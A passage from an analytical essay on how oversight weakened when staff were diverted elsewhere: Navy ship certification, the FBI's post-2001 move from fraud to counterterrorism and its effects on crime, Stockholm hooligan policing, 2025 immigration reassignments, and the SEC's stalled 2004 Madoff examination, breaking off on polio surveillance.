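The Navy cancelled all the mitigation plans in October 2017 and reorganised how it certified ships for sea. Any operation outside the surface force commander's rules now required notice to a four-star fleet commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019). Such exceptions had previously needed only routine paperwork, and the fleet commander would now be accountable for them.

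Pendleton (2018), in *Navy and Marine Corps*, found that the share of expired certifications on cruisers and destroyers in Japan fell from 41% in September 2017 to 9% in November 2018, and was under 3% on ships in operation. The Navy had set aside time for training and required several high-level approvals before a ship could operate uncertified. The figures show that crews were taking the tests again, but not that the tests had become better at finding weak crews. The Comprehensive Review had also asked for better tests, recommending that crews be assessed in heavy traffic and emergencies.

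Crews remained short of time. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimated from a survey that 14% of officers slept at least seven hours a day on their most recent deployment, while 67% slept five hours or less. In October 2016, surface ships had on average 8% fewer enlisted sailors than the Navy's own studies called for, and by September 2020 the shortage had grown to 15%. The Navy told Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023) that its surface ships had 14 more sailors on average than in the summer of 2017. But GAO reported in September 2024 that 63% of executive officers, who are second-in-command of their ships, said crew shortages made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult, according to Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*.

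By January 2026 the Navy had carried out four of the eight recommendations GAO made in 2021. It now collects data on fatigue and counts vacancies against the crew a ship actually needs. It has not yet dealt with the causes of sailors' lack of sleep, and expects to decide by September 2027 how to fund and introduce a system for managing fatigue. When it decides how many sailors each ship needs, it does not yet fully account for the hours a new training programme will take.

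## Investigators moved to counterterrorism after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) moved agents from fraud, drugs and violent crime to counterterrorism. This emergency had an exact date, whereas demand for the Seventh Fleet's ships grew gradually, and nobody can say exactly when it began to displace the testing of crews. Some FBI field offices moved many more agents than others, so researchers could compare areas that lost many fraud investigators with areas that lost few.

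The FBI's criminal work is only partly routine oversight, because agents respond to crimes that victims report as well as looking for unnoticed ones. But fraud is often slow and hidden, and the chance of an investigation may deter it, as the chance of an inspection keeps some kitchens clean.

### How many agents moved

In May 2002 the FBI issued a new list of ten priorities, with counterterrorism first, white-collar crime seventh and violent crime eighth. In *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General compared how the bureau allocated its field agents in fiscal years 2000 and 2003. It counted both funded positions, which are the agents headquarters planned to put on each kind of crime, and agents used, which are calculated from time records. Three agents who each spend a third of their time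 on a case count as one agent used.

| Programme | Funded positions, 2000 | Funded positions, 2003 | Change | Agents used, 2000 | Agents used, 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and organised crime | 2,279 | 1,521 | −33% | 2,343 | 1,311 | −44% |
| Violent crime | 2,004 | 1,710 | −15% | 2,056 | 1,432 | −30% |
| White-collar crime | 2,460 | 2,303 | −6% | 2,426 | 1,904 | −22% |

The audit's text gives smaller losses than its charts for the number of agents used on violent crime and white-collar crime. The text's figures would make both falls about 20%. Even on those figures, the fall in agents used on white-collar crime was about three times the 6% cut in positions that the FBI had planned.

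GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004) separated permanent transfers from temporary ones. Since the attacks, the FBI had permanently moved 674 field positions from drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime to counterterrorism and counterintelligence. About 550 of them came from the drug programme, which the FBI chose partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already led federal work on drugs. The FBI also kept borrowing agents from all three programmes as terrorism work required, without changing their official assignments. The fraud squads lost agents mostly through these temporary loans.

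In *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI's criminal programmes had 1,143 fewer funded positions in fiscal 2004 than in 2000. They also used 1,279 fewer agents than the positions they still had, and senior officials said those agents had gone to terrorism work as needs arose. Together, the two numbers give the well-known reduction of "more than 2,400 agents".

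The sum overstates the loss by about a tenth because it compares positions funded in 2000 with agents used in 2004, and the FBI had not used all of its criminal positions in 2000 either. The number of agents actually working on traditional crime fell from 6,664 to 4,474, a drop of 2,190, or about a third.

The attacks caused only part of that drop. Criminal programmes lost 440 funded positions in fiscal 2001, which ended 19 days after the attacks. The White House budget office had earlier ordered the FBI to cut funded positions because it believed the bureau could not afford them all. From 2001 to 2004 the programmes lost another 703, close to GAO's count of 674 permanent transfers.

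In April 2007, Shukovsky, Johnson and Lathrop reported in the Seattle Post-Intelligencer article *Terrorism probes cut deeply into other FBI work* that the government had still not replaced about 2,400 agents, a figure that matches the inspector general's total. According to HeraldNet's *Terrorism focus pulls FBI off some cases*, a summary of the same investigation, the bureau grew from about 11,000 agents to 12,575 over eight years and assigned virtually all the additional agents to counterterrorism. It could have assigned some of them to the fraud squads instead.

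During the 2008 financial crisis, ProPublica described the FBI as scrambling to regain ground on financial crime. *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013), from the Syracuse University research group TRAC, estimated that white-collar prosecutions recommended by the FBI would be 45% lower in fiscal 2013 than ten years earlier. The bureau had 13,812 agents by 2012. By then, so much else had changed that the attacks can explain only part of the decline.

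### How the borrowing worked

FBI headquarters told field offices that no terrorism lead could go unaddressed. Managers applied this rule in several ways that together drained the criminal squads:

- When an agent left any squad, a criminal squad absorbed the vacancy, because managers kept the counterterrorism squads fully staffed.
- When a counterterrorism agent went away on temporary duty, a criminal agent usually filled in. When a criminal agent went away, the squad normally worked one agent short.
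- Each office had a surveillance team that all its squads were supposed to share. In many offices the counterterrorism squads monopolised it, so fraud and drug agents had to do their own surveillance and had less time for other leads.

None of these decisions required anyone to determine how much fraud investigation the country could give up. The inspector general recommended that the FBI work out its real needs and set staffing levels that offices could follow. A budget for 2,342 white-collar crime positions in 2004 was misleading if managers could borrow the agents for counterterrorism whenever a lead came in.

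Dedicated funding did not fully prevent the FBI from reassigning agents either. In 2004, the FBI received separate funding for 420 agents to investigate health care fraud but used about 380. It told GAO that its costs for this work included more than agents' salaries. That may explain how the money was spent, but the work still had about 40 fewer agents than were funded.

Head counts also understate the loss of skill. Prosecutors and other officials told the inspector general that experienced agents tended to work on terrorism and less experienced ones on crime, and FBI managers generally confirmed this. Some managers feared that agents on criminal cases would burn out handling the same caseloads in smaller squads. Morale was also falling because most of the recognition went to agents on terrorism cases.

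Brent Braun, who had supervised white-collar investigations at the FBI's Los Angeles office, told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes*) that the office had about 185 agents on white-collar crime, civil rights and corruption when he retired in 2003. He had heard that the number had since fallen to about 75. Prosecutors often had to put investigations on hold while agents took temporary terrorism assignments, and Debra Yang, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, sometimes negotiated to keep individual agents on important cases.

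The Postal Inspection Service offered to lead some fraud cases so that work could continue when FBI agents left. It took over five cases but had only about 20 people to handle all mail fraud in the area. Yang and the head of the FBI office's criminal division both defended the shift to counterterrorism, with Yang saying, "We need to have agents working terrorism."

### Which cases the FBI dropped

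The FBI reduced some kinds of fraud work more than others. Before August 2002, field offices could investigate bank frauds with losses above $25,000 without asking headquarters. Headquarters then raised the threshold to $100,000. The number of agents working on bank frauds below $100,000 fell from 111 in fiscal 2000 to 20 in 2004, while the number investigating corporate fraud rose.

When TRAC published figures showing a steep fall in the FBI's referrals of cases to prosecutors, the bureau's main defence was that it was doing fewer low-end fraud and drug cases. *Criminal referrals by FBI plummet*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes John Miller, an assistant director, calling these "the easy layups". Hundreds of agents had meanwhile worked on the major corporate scandals at Enron, HealthSouth and Qwest. A referral count gives the Enron investigation the same weight as one into a forged cheque,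 so a fall in the count can exaggerate the loss of enforcement.

One of the newspaper's numbers also looks doubtful. It reported that the FBI had made 2,300 white-collar referrals in the previous year, 82% fewer than in 2001. That implies about 12,800 referrals in 2001. GAO counted 6,941 from the FBI that year and 12,792 from all federal agencies together, so the newspaper may have compared the FBI's later figure with the 2001 total for all agencies. Using GAO's 2001 figure for the FBI, the drop would still be about 67%.

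The FBI's official priorities did not protect its work on health care fraud or public corruption. Health care fraud was its second-highest priority in financial crime, yet agents' time on it and the number of new cases both fell between 2000 and 2004. Work on public corruption, its highest criminal priority, also declined. The FBI gave the inspector general evidence that it had increased its work in both areas in 2005.

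Offenders can also take advantage of a threshold. One federal prosecutor told GAO that criminals appeared to know about the higher limit and were passing counterfeit cheques for just under that amount. By 2007, according to HeraldNet, frauds with losses under $150,000 had little chance of FBI attention. Chip Burrus, another assistant director, compared this policy to triage.

Some large losses apparently went uninvestigated as well. HeraldNet described a 75-year-old widow near Seattle who said a man had swindled her out of more than $1 million. Her lawyer sent the details to the local FBI office in 2005 and said it never responded. A court ordered the man to repay her, but prosecutors had not charged him. A single case cannot show how often this happened, and the FBI may have had reasons to decline it that the lawyer did not know.

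### Whether other agencies filled the gap

The FBI's withdrawal may do little harm if other agencies take over its cases, so GAO counted referrals to federal prosecutors from every agency. The middle column below shows the total minus the FBI's referrals.

| Referrals, fiscal 2001 to 2003 | FBI | Other federal agencies | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 2,994 to 1,840 | 19,700 to 20,412 | 22,694 to 22,252 |
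| White-collar crime | 6,941 to 5,331 | 5,851 to 6,726 | 12,792 to 12,057 |
| Violent crime | 5,003 to 4,491 | 9,543 to 14,232 | 14,546 to 18,723 |

Total drug referrals fell by only 2%, and violent crime referrals rose by 29%. An FBI official attributed the rise to a national effort against gangs, so it would probably have happened even without the FBI's withdrawal. For white-collar crime, other agencies added 875 referrals, just over half of the 1,610 the FBI no longer made.

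GAO found its data inconclusive about how the shift affected federal law enforcement. That was reasonable given only two years of figures, but it is weak evidence that the shift did no harm. Investigations can take years, and one prosecutor pointed out that many of the cases then reaching his office had begun before the attacks. GAO could not assess the quality of the cases or identify investigations that the FBI would have opened with more agents. For white-collar and violent crime, it had only referral counts and interviews with officials.

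A year later the inspector general studied particular crimes and reached firmer conclusions. It found gaps in the investigation of bank fraud, especially smaller cases, and to a lesser extent of telemarketing fraud and wire fraud (fraud by phone or electronic message). No other agency had taken on a much larger role in investigating any of these crimes. Officials at five of the seven federal prosecutors' offices it visited described a significant gap in the investigation of financial crime. Local police often lacked the expertise, money or legal authority to pursue fraud across state lines.

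The inspector general's survey of state and local police seems to contradict this. Of 3,514 agencies, 1,265 responded, and most reported little effect. Only 9% thought the FBI's shift had harmed their work on white-collar crime, compared with 5% to 6% for other crimes. But the survey asked about the effect on the agencies' own operations. A small police department that never investigated bank fraud would notice no change in its own work when the FBI stopped investigating bank fraud.

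Drug enforcement held up better. DEA managers reported no harm to their work in large cities, although some worried about smaller cities where the FBI had been the main federal agency. The FBI made its largest permanent cut in this field, but the evidence of a gap is weaker than for fraud, which had no specialist agency like the DEA.

### Whether fraud increased

Counts of agents and referrals cannot show whether more people committed fraud. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, used differences between FBI field offices, which had responded very differently to the new priorities, to find out. Miami, for example, kept about the same number of financial crime squads between 2000 and 2004, according to the inspector general, while Phoenix started with five white-collar squads and ended with fewer.

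Nguyen used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected or less affected group over the same period. Suppose that reported frauds rise from 100 to 150 in an area whose FBI office moved many agents, and from 100 to 120 in an area whose office moved few. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the shift for all 50 additional frauds in the first area. But frauds rose by 20 where little had changed, perhaps because of the economy. Subtracting that leaves 30:

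(150 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 30

When offices differ by degree, researchers usually estimate an equation such as

*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β*(*S*ᵢ × *A*ₜ) + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *Y* is the amount of fraud in area *i* in year *t*. The term *a* captures lasting differences between areas, such as the number of banks, and *b* captures changes that affect every area in a given year. *S* is the size of the local shift to counterterrorism, *A* is 1 after the attacks and 0 before them, and *e* is the remaining variation. The coefficient *β* measures how much more fraud rose where the shift was larger.

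An office might have moved more agents because it already had less fraud to investigate, which would distort the result. Nguyen therefore also used the size of the local Muslim population to estimate how moving agents affected fraud. The idea is that the attacks brought more counterterrorism work to offices in areas with more Muslim residents, for reasons unrelated to local fraud.

Nguyen found that offices that shifted more effort to counterterrorism cut their referrals of white-collar cases to prosecutors by more. The areas they covered also had larger increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading (trading shares on confidential information) and fraud within financial institutions. GAO's referral counts did not measure these changes in crime.

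Authorities usually record fewer crimes when investigators leave, so weaker detection is unlikely to explain a larger rise in recorded crime in the areas that lost more investigators.

The result still depends on some assumptions:

- **Fraud would have followed similar trends in both kinds of area without the shift.** Muslim populations are concentrated in large cities, where finance is also concentrated. If the stock market slump or the housing boom affected fraud differently there, the method could mistake that effect for the loss of agents. Similar trends before 2001 would make this less likely but could not rule it out.
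- **Nothing else changed more in the affected areas.** A DEA supervisor told GAO that local police had also moved officers from drug squads to counterterrorism. If other agencies did the same with fraud investigators, the estimate includes the effect of their absence as well as the FBI's.
- **Better detection did not drive the rise.** Banks faced stricter duties to report suspicious transactions after the attacks. If those in the affected areas became especially watchful, they might have reported more wire fraud even if the true amount stayed the same.
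- **Offenders did not simply move.** If fraudsters switched from well-policed areas to poorly policed ones, the gap between the areas would grow by more than the total amount of fraud.

The insider trading result helps with the third point, because stricter bank reporting would not obviously reveal more insider trading. *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (Nguyen and Quoc Nguyen, 2015) also supports the general mechanism. It examined office closures at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Insider trading at nearby companies rose significantly compared with similar companies that had not lost a nearby office. No terrorist threat confounded this comparison, although the commission's reasons for closing those offices may have done so.

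Nguyen's wording became more cautious. In the 2018 doctoral thesis, also called *The effectiveness of white-collar crime enforcement*, Nguyen asked whether the FBI's shift "lead[s] to" less enforcement. In the 2021 article, Nguyen asked whether the new priority was "associated with" weaker enforcement, but still described an increase in crime resulting from reduced oversight. The evidence that less investigation led to more fraud is fairly good, and is the best available for any part of the FBI's shift.

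Difference-in-differences cannot measure the total national effect. If fraud rose everywhere because every office cut back, the comparison cancels out the part of the rise that all offices shared. In 2007, the Seattle Post-Intelligencer estimated that about 2,000 more white-collar criminals nationwide would have been in prison if the FBI had kept investigating financial crime at its earlier rate. This estimate assumes that the supply of good cases would have stayed the same.

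The benefits are even harder to measure. The FBI referred 1,198 terrorism matters to prosecutors in fiscal 2004, up from 150 in 2000. Miller argued that the shift had been worthwhile because six and a half years had passed without a successful terrorist attack on US soil. Attacks on the scale of September 2001 are so rare that several years without one would have been likely anyway, but they do so much harm that preventing one could have justified a great deal of additional fraud. Nobody knows whether the transferred agents prevented such an attack, or whether the last few hundred agents transferred contributed much.

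An emergency can also increase oversight. Nguyen, Fan and Wu studied regional offices of the Environmental Protection Agency after major hurricanes. Inspectors in the affected regions visited undamaged facilities more often and for longer than inspectors elsewhere, and those facilities released fewer toxic chemicals. The researchers suggest that the disasters made regulators more aware of risk. A terrorist attack does not give FBI agents a new reason to worry about bank fraud in the way that a hurricane reminds environmental inspectors of the dangers of a chemical plant.

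### Football police in Stockholm

The economists Panu Poutvaara and Mikael Priks published a similar study in 2009 about a Stockholm police unit that gathered intelligence on football hooligans. Commanders reassigned the unit after the September 2001 attacks and again after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 500 Swedes. Poutvaara and Priks found that hooligan violence increased when the unit was away.

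The case has an advantage over the FBI's because neither disaster had any obvious connection with Swedish football. There were also two reassignments, so a coincidence that affected violence in 2001 would have to recur more than three years later to produce the same pattern. Still, two episodes are very few, and a club rivalry or a change in a hooligan group's leadership might have coincided with either.

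The violence data were self-reported, so the count did not depend on police being there to see a fight, whereas the Coast Guard's count of illegal fishing did depend on its presence. But people may exaggerate their fights or forget them, and they might report more freely when they feel that nobody is watching. The study supports the idea that removing specialist investigators can quickly change behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in another city or for another kind of crime.

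### Immigration enforcement in 2025

In 2025 the US government moved federal agents again, this time to help deport immigrants. Tritt (2025), in *The impact of reassigning 6,700 federal workers to immigration*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, put together a count mainly from press reports:

| Agency | Staff reassigned or given immigration duties |
|---|---|
| Justice Department agencies, including the FBI | about 2,000 |
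| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | about 2,050 |
| Homeland Security Investigations | 1,800 |
| Diplomatic Security Service | about 600 |
| Internal Revenue Service | at least 250 |
| **Total** | **about 6,700** |

The FBI had to supply about 900 people, 45% of the first group. Its field offices reportedly told agents to spend up to a third of their time on immigration. The DEA moved about a quarter of its workload. The total excludes this shift and staff from two agencies that had not published numbers.

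The ATF had told about 80% of its agents to add immigration to their existing duties. They make up nearly a third of the 6,700 people counted, so the total is larger than the number of full-time transfers. Some may be counted twice, because the first row also includes ATF agents sent to the Department of Homeland Security. Homeland Security Investigations was already part of that department, so its 1,800 agents changed the kind of work they did but not their employer. Agencies therefore probably lost less investigative time than the total suggests, though the published counts do not measure the difference. The postal inspector general's review showed that an agency may also contribute to immigration work without losing much capacity.

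Tritt reported that white-collar prosecutions were 10% lower at the end of March 2025 than a year earlier. Weapons prosecutions from the ATF had fallen by 5% and drug prosecutions from the DEA by 10.7%. As Tritt acknowledged, most of the staff changes had not taken full effect by then, so they cannot explain much of the decline. The DEA's drug prosecutions had already fallen by 35.4% over five years.

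Later evidence points to reduced capacity for financial cases, although not all of it involves immigration. Law360's *Data Reveals Pivot In Feds Financial Fraud Priorities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's Fraud Section grew to 200 lawyers in a reorganisation, partly by absorbing consumer protection staff, but that its capacity to prosecute fraud in financial markets fell by about a third from earlier years. The department also directed FBI resources away from some white-collar investigations. *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*, a review of cases from 2016 to 2025 by the consultancy Brattle, found that prosecutions of traditional financial fraud had declined in recent years as the government focused more on national security, public funds and consumer protection.

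The administration defended both the move to immigration enforcement and the reduction in white-collar enforcement. Its goal of one million deportations a year required more people than the immigration agencies had. It also wanted less white-collar enforcement for its own sake. Matthew Galeotti, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued in a memo that "overbroad and unchecked" enforcement burdened American businesses and harmed the national interest.

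That second aim makes the case different from the FBI's shift after 2001, when the bureau still wanted to investigate fraud but gave it up because it thought terrorism mattered more. In 2025, officials would probably have cut some white-collar work even if they had needed no agents for deportations. A fall in prosecutions could come from the transfers, the policy or both, and a comparison over time cannot separate them. Comparing field offices, as Nguyen did, would also be difficult if the government sent the most agents to immigration in the same places where it most wanted to change other policies.

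An elected government is entitled to change its enforcement priorities, and people who want more deportations may accept losing fraud cases to get them. To judge that trade-off, they need to know how much other work is being given up. Supervisors allegedly told FBI agents to avoid recording in writing their move away from national security work. If so, Congress and the public would have had more trouble measuring the transfer than they did after 2001, when the inspector general used the FBI's time records to show that the shift was larger than planned.

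A political priority also lasts as long as its supporters hold power and still want it. An emergency may end sooner, although the FBI's experience shows that staff can stay away long afterwards. In July 2025 Congress funded 10,000 new immigration officers, who might eventually have freed the borrowed agents to return, but Tritt doubted that the immigration service could recruit that many suitable people. Some FBI agents had already returned to counterterrorism by August because officials feared Iranian retaliation after US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Fraud seldom poses such a visible threat, so fraud investigators would have had a weaker case for getting their colleagues back.

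## The Madoff examination set aside in 2004

In the spring of 2004, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff in Washington stopped working on an examination of the New York broker Bernard Madoff. An inspector general later traced the case through the agency, showing what happened to it when the people working on it left. The evidence on the FBI's loss of fraud agents is mainly statistical and cannot show this for particular cases.

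Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme. He told clients he was investing their money in the shares of large American companies and in related options, and sent them statements showing steady profits. He invented the trades and paid clients' withdrawals with money that other clients had put in.

Madoff confessed in December 2008. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), committee chairman Christopher Dodd put the theft at $50 billion or more. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, a 457-page report of August 2009, covers 16 years of missed warnings. A month later, the office released *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), in which outside consultants reworked two of the examinations.

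A complaint had prompted the Washington examination, so it was not strictly routine oversight. But the suspected problem was hidden and had no deadline, which made the examination as easy to postpone as a routine kitchen inspection.

### Two examinations of one firm

| Date | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Receives a hedge fund manager's complaint about Madoff | |
| December 2003 | Opens an examination after a second tip | |
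| April 2004 | Stops work | Finds another firm's e-mails doubting Madoff's trades |
| Around the end of 2004 | | Opens its own examination |
| May 2005 | Learns of New York's examination | Learns of Washington's from Madoff |
| 2 June 2005 | | An examiner concludes that Madoff is not front-running |
| 9 June 2005 | Sends its files to New York | |

The hedge fund manager's firm had looked into Madoff in 1998 and again in 2003. The hedge fund manager asked whether the market was large enough for the $8 billion to $10 billion that Madoff supposedly traded, and why his returns had so little to do with share prices. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the inspector general's evidence to the Senate, reports that an SEC manager later said the complaint described "indicia of a Ponzi scheme".

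The examinations office had no procedure for handling complaints, and nobody took charge of this one for more than six months. Then the SEC's enforcement division passed on a tip that Madoff might be front-running, which means trading just before a customer's large order to profit from the price change that order will cause. The Washington team specialised in that offence, and its mid-December 2003 plan dealt almost entirely with it.

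Examiners who look for front-running assume that the broker is trading. They compare the times of the broker's trades with the times of customers' orders, and if the broker supplies invented records, the comparison may well clear him. As a safeguard, the team planned to ask the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator that collected trading data from its members, for its records of Madoff's trades. Staff drafted the request letter but never sent it. Kotz told the Senate that, according to the staff, the data would have taken too long to review.

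### How the work stopped

The team worked on Madoff steadily until about April 2004, and some of its members were suspicious. Handwritten notes from 29 January raise the possibility that he did not use the strategy he described. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC lawyer raised Madoff concerns but was rebuffed* reports that Genevievette Walker-Lightfoot, a lawyer on the team, e-mailed a supervisor that Madoff's information didn't add up. She suggested questions for his firm, several of them about what later proved to be parts of the fraud.

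Supervisors then told the team to concentrate on mutual funds. A scandal had broken in September 2003 over fund companies that let favoured customers trade rapidly in and out of their funds at other investors' expense, a practice called market timing. The Madoff examiners moved to a related sweep, a set of inspections of many firms on one subject. It covered revenue sharing, in which fund companies pay brokers who sell their funds. Nobody resumed the Madoff examination when the sweep ended.

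It is not clear that anyone decided to drop the Madoff examination. Jacqueline Wood, another lawyer on the team, told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) under oath that she was probably handling between five and ten matters at the time. She remembered that market-timing work had come in suddenly and required documents quickly, and thought she might have worked on Madoff when other projects were quiet. She did not recall anyone telling her to put the examination aside and said, "It just happened that way." The team's branch chief had been promoted in February, and the office never appointed a successor to supervise the daily work.

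Workload explains the 11-month gap in the Madoff examination better than favouritism does. E-mails from the time refer to the need to focus on mutual funds, and other examinations in the office also stalled. Matthew Daugherty, a colleague of Wood's, testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that examinations sometimes sat untouched for several months while staff worked on other priorities, though he agreed that 11 months was a long time. Favouritism is a possible explanation because Eric Swanson, an assistant director involved in the examination, later married Madoff's niece, but the Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the relationship influenced the SEC's work.

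### Unfinished work that left no trace

The team had not entered the examination in the SEC's tracking system, and its part of the office regularly left new examinations out of it. The team also wrote no closing report. One employee kept a spreadsheet of open projects, and a senior manager believed that she was following up on them, but the employee testified that this was the job of each project's supervisors.

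In April 2004, after the team had stopped work, Swanson described the examination as ongoing, according to Lincoln Daily News (2009). He later explained that an examination on hold still counted as ongoing. Under that definition, colleagues could not tell from the word "ongoing" whether an examination was active or had been abandoned but not closed.

An examination prompted by a complaint has no due date, so agencies cannot count it as overdue when staff stop working on it, as they can with a late restaurant inspection or a lapsed ship certification. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended setting a due date through a form of backlog register, which would alert the SEC's chairman to any such examination still open after 180 days. The register would have alerted the chairman to the Madoff examination in mid-June 2004, roughly two months after work on it stopped.

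In April 2004, the same month that Washington set its own lead aside, examiners in New York found a very good lead during a routine examination of another investment firm. The firm's internal e-mails raised the same suspicion about Madoff. Its employees had worked out that he could not be trading options on an exchange, because too few changed hands there, and that he could hardly have found enough private counterparties either.

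The New York office then waited about eight months for one examiner who was thought to understand options. Its examination had much the same narrow focus as the Washington office's, adding only cherry-picking, which means giving profitable trades to favoured accounts. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff told the New York examiners that Washington had already requested the same information.

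On 26 May 2005, Swanson asked a colleague to remind him what they had done with the examination. "Nothing's happened since we last spoke," the colleague replied. Two weeks later, the Washington office sent its papers to the New York office without a summary of findings or open questions. By then, a New York examiner had concluded that Madoff was not front-running.

A proper record would have given the New York office corroboration, though perhaps not many new facts, since the e-mails it had found already contained several of the hedge fund manager's points. Two professional investors had separately concluded that Madoff's account of his trading did not make sense, but for a year each SEC office knew of only one of them. An entry in the tracking system might also have led the offices to pool their staff instead of embarrassing themselves in front of Madoff.

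### Would the examination have caught him?

To test what outside records would have shown, the inspector general's consultants requested the kind of data that the unsent letter had sought. They checked 14 stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded over four days in March 2005 for Kingate, one of the funds that placed clients' money with him. For every stock on every day, Kingate's statements showed at least twice the volume that Madoff's whole firm had reported. On 14 March, for example, the statements showed Kingate trading 1,643,600 shares of Oracle, while the firm had reported about 136,850.

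The consultants also compared the shares listed in Madoff's paperwork with those in his firm's account at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of the securities that brokers hold. On 26 January 2005, the paperwork for another fund, Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, while the account held 90,200 shares of those companies. The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that such a comparison would probably have led examiners to the fraud, or at least to the fictitious trades.

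The consultants knew what they were looking for, and some checks would have been harder. On certain days Madoff claimed to hold only US Treasury bills, which he could have kept with foreign institutions that the SEC did not supervise. Daugherty pointed out that NASD had no options data, and that an examiner would go to the New York Stock Exchange for data on shares listed there. But Oracle traded on Nasdaq, so NASD's records alone should have exposed a large gap. Although the examiners were pursuing the wrong question, outside data could still have led them to the fraud.

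The team dropped this check in December 2003, when it failed to send the letter, about four months before it dropped the examination and moved to mutual funds. A longer examination would therefore have helped only if someone had revived the check. Senior managers told the inspector general that after ruling out front-running they would probably have verified Madoff's returns and found out who held the assets. They said this after the fraud became public, and their own plan had included neither step.

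New York's examination is the best available guide to what would have happened if the examination set aside in 2004 had continued. The New York staff spent several months reviewing documents and interviewing Madoff, and still missed the fraud. Madoff said his London brokers cleared trades through Barclays, so the examiners asked the bank for records of his trading. Barclays replied that his newly opened account had no recent activity but that a British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company. The examiners never contacted the affiliate. When they proposed visiting the funds that invested with Madoff, their supervisor refused, partly because he feared a lawsuit. They closed the examination without learning how Madoff made his returns.

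Kotz counted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's advisory business between 1992 and 2008, none of which verified his trades with an independent third party. Given that record, finishing the Washington examination would probably have given the SEC only a small additional chance of catching the fraud, although the Washington office had some advantages over the New York office, including Walker-Lightfoot's questions and direct contact with the hedge fund manager.

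The staff shortage may have done more damage before the transfer than the transfer itself did. Wood had joined the SEC only in September 2003. She had no formal training in examinations and found experienced colleagues harder to consult when they were busy. A heavy workload also makes it tempting to skip a large set of trading data, but this check could have been small. Daugherty said that getting a limited sample from NASD "shouldn't even be a problem at all", and the consultants needed only a few days of trading. Senator Richard Shelby told the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC "does not know how to use the information and resources it already has". His criticism was harsh on lawyers handling up to ten matters at once, but the unsent letter supports it.

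### What the other work achieved

The SEC had earlier overlooked the abuses behind the mutual fund scandal. GAO's *Mutual Fund Trading Abuses* found that press articles and academic studies had described the risks of market timing before September 2003. The SEC had not looked for market timing abuses, partly because it thought other work more important, according to PLANSPONSOR's *GAO*, a trade-press summary of the audit. The examiners who left the Madoff examination were therefore helping the SEC catch up on an area it had neglected, and Madoff was neglected as a result.

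The SEC did get results on mutual funds. GAO recorded that by the end of February 2005 the agency had settled market-timing cases against investment advisers and adopted new rules for funds. *IA/IC Targeting* (2004), an internal SEC audit, reports that a senior examinations official also led a task force to design a better surveillance system for the industry. GAO thought it too early to judge some of these changes. The results also came from the whole agency, and they do not show what the revenue-sharing sweep found or how much the Madoff team contributed to it.

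An earlier transfer in the same office had a clearer benefit. In spring 2003 Daugherty was leading an examination of trading in a popular fund that tracked Nasdaq shares, which covered Madoff's legitimate share-dealing business among others. After press reports of abuses at the New York Stock Exchange, managers moved him to an inspection there. He and his colleagues worked six or seven days a week and finished in about six months, instead of the one or two years a full inspection usually took. They and colleagues in regional offices found that traders on every exchange were putting their own orders ahead of customers', and the SEC brought enforcement actions.

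Other staff continued the examination that Daugherty had left, and by November they believed that Madoff was failing to get customers the best available prices. Daugherty did not know how the examination ended. It concerned real trades in Madoff's legitimate business, so finishing it would probably not have exposed the Ponzi scheme.

The choice in 2004 is harder to defend. Market timing had harmed many investors, so the SEC had good reason to treat mutual funds as urgent. But the Madoff complaint was specific and came from a source examiners considered highly credible, so the chance of finding something serious was far higher than in a routine examination. Exposing the fraud that year would have spared everyone who gave Madoff money over the next four and a half years. The SEC could have kept nearly all its staff on mutual funds and still had one examiner send the letter to NASD and compare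 a few stocks.

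## Polio surveillance and drug-factory inspections during epidemics

The SEC's records did not show that its Washington examiners had stopped work on Madoff. The worldwide campaign against polio keeps much more careful records of its surveillance. They show how surveillance changed when governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) borrowed polio staff to fight Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also inspected far fewer drug factories in 2020, but mainly because inspectors could not travel, so this case is closer to suspension than diversion.

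### How polio surveillance works

Most people who catch polio are never paralysed, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices. Health workers therefore look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness of the limbs, in children under 15. Umutesi, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance performance*, describe the procedure:

1. A clinic or hospital reports a newly paralysed child, ideally within seven days.
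2. A surveillance officer collects two stool samples within 14 days of the paralysis and sends them to an accredited laboratory.
3. If the laboratory finds poliovirus, the child has polio. If it finds none and the samples arrived on time and in good condition, officials attribute the paralysis to something else.
4. If the samples were late or spoiled, an officer revisits the child after about 60 days. An expert committee reviews the case if the paralysis remains, or if the child has died or cannot be found.

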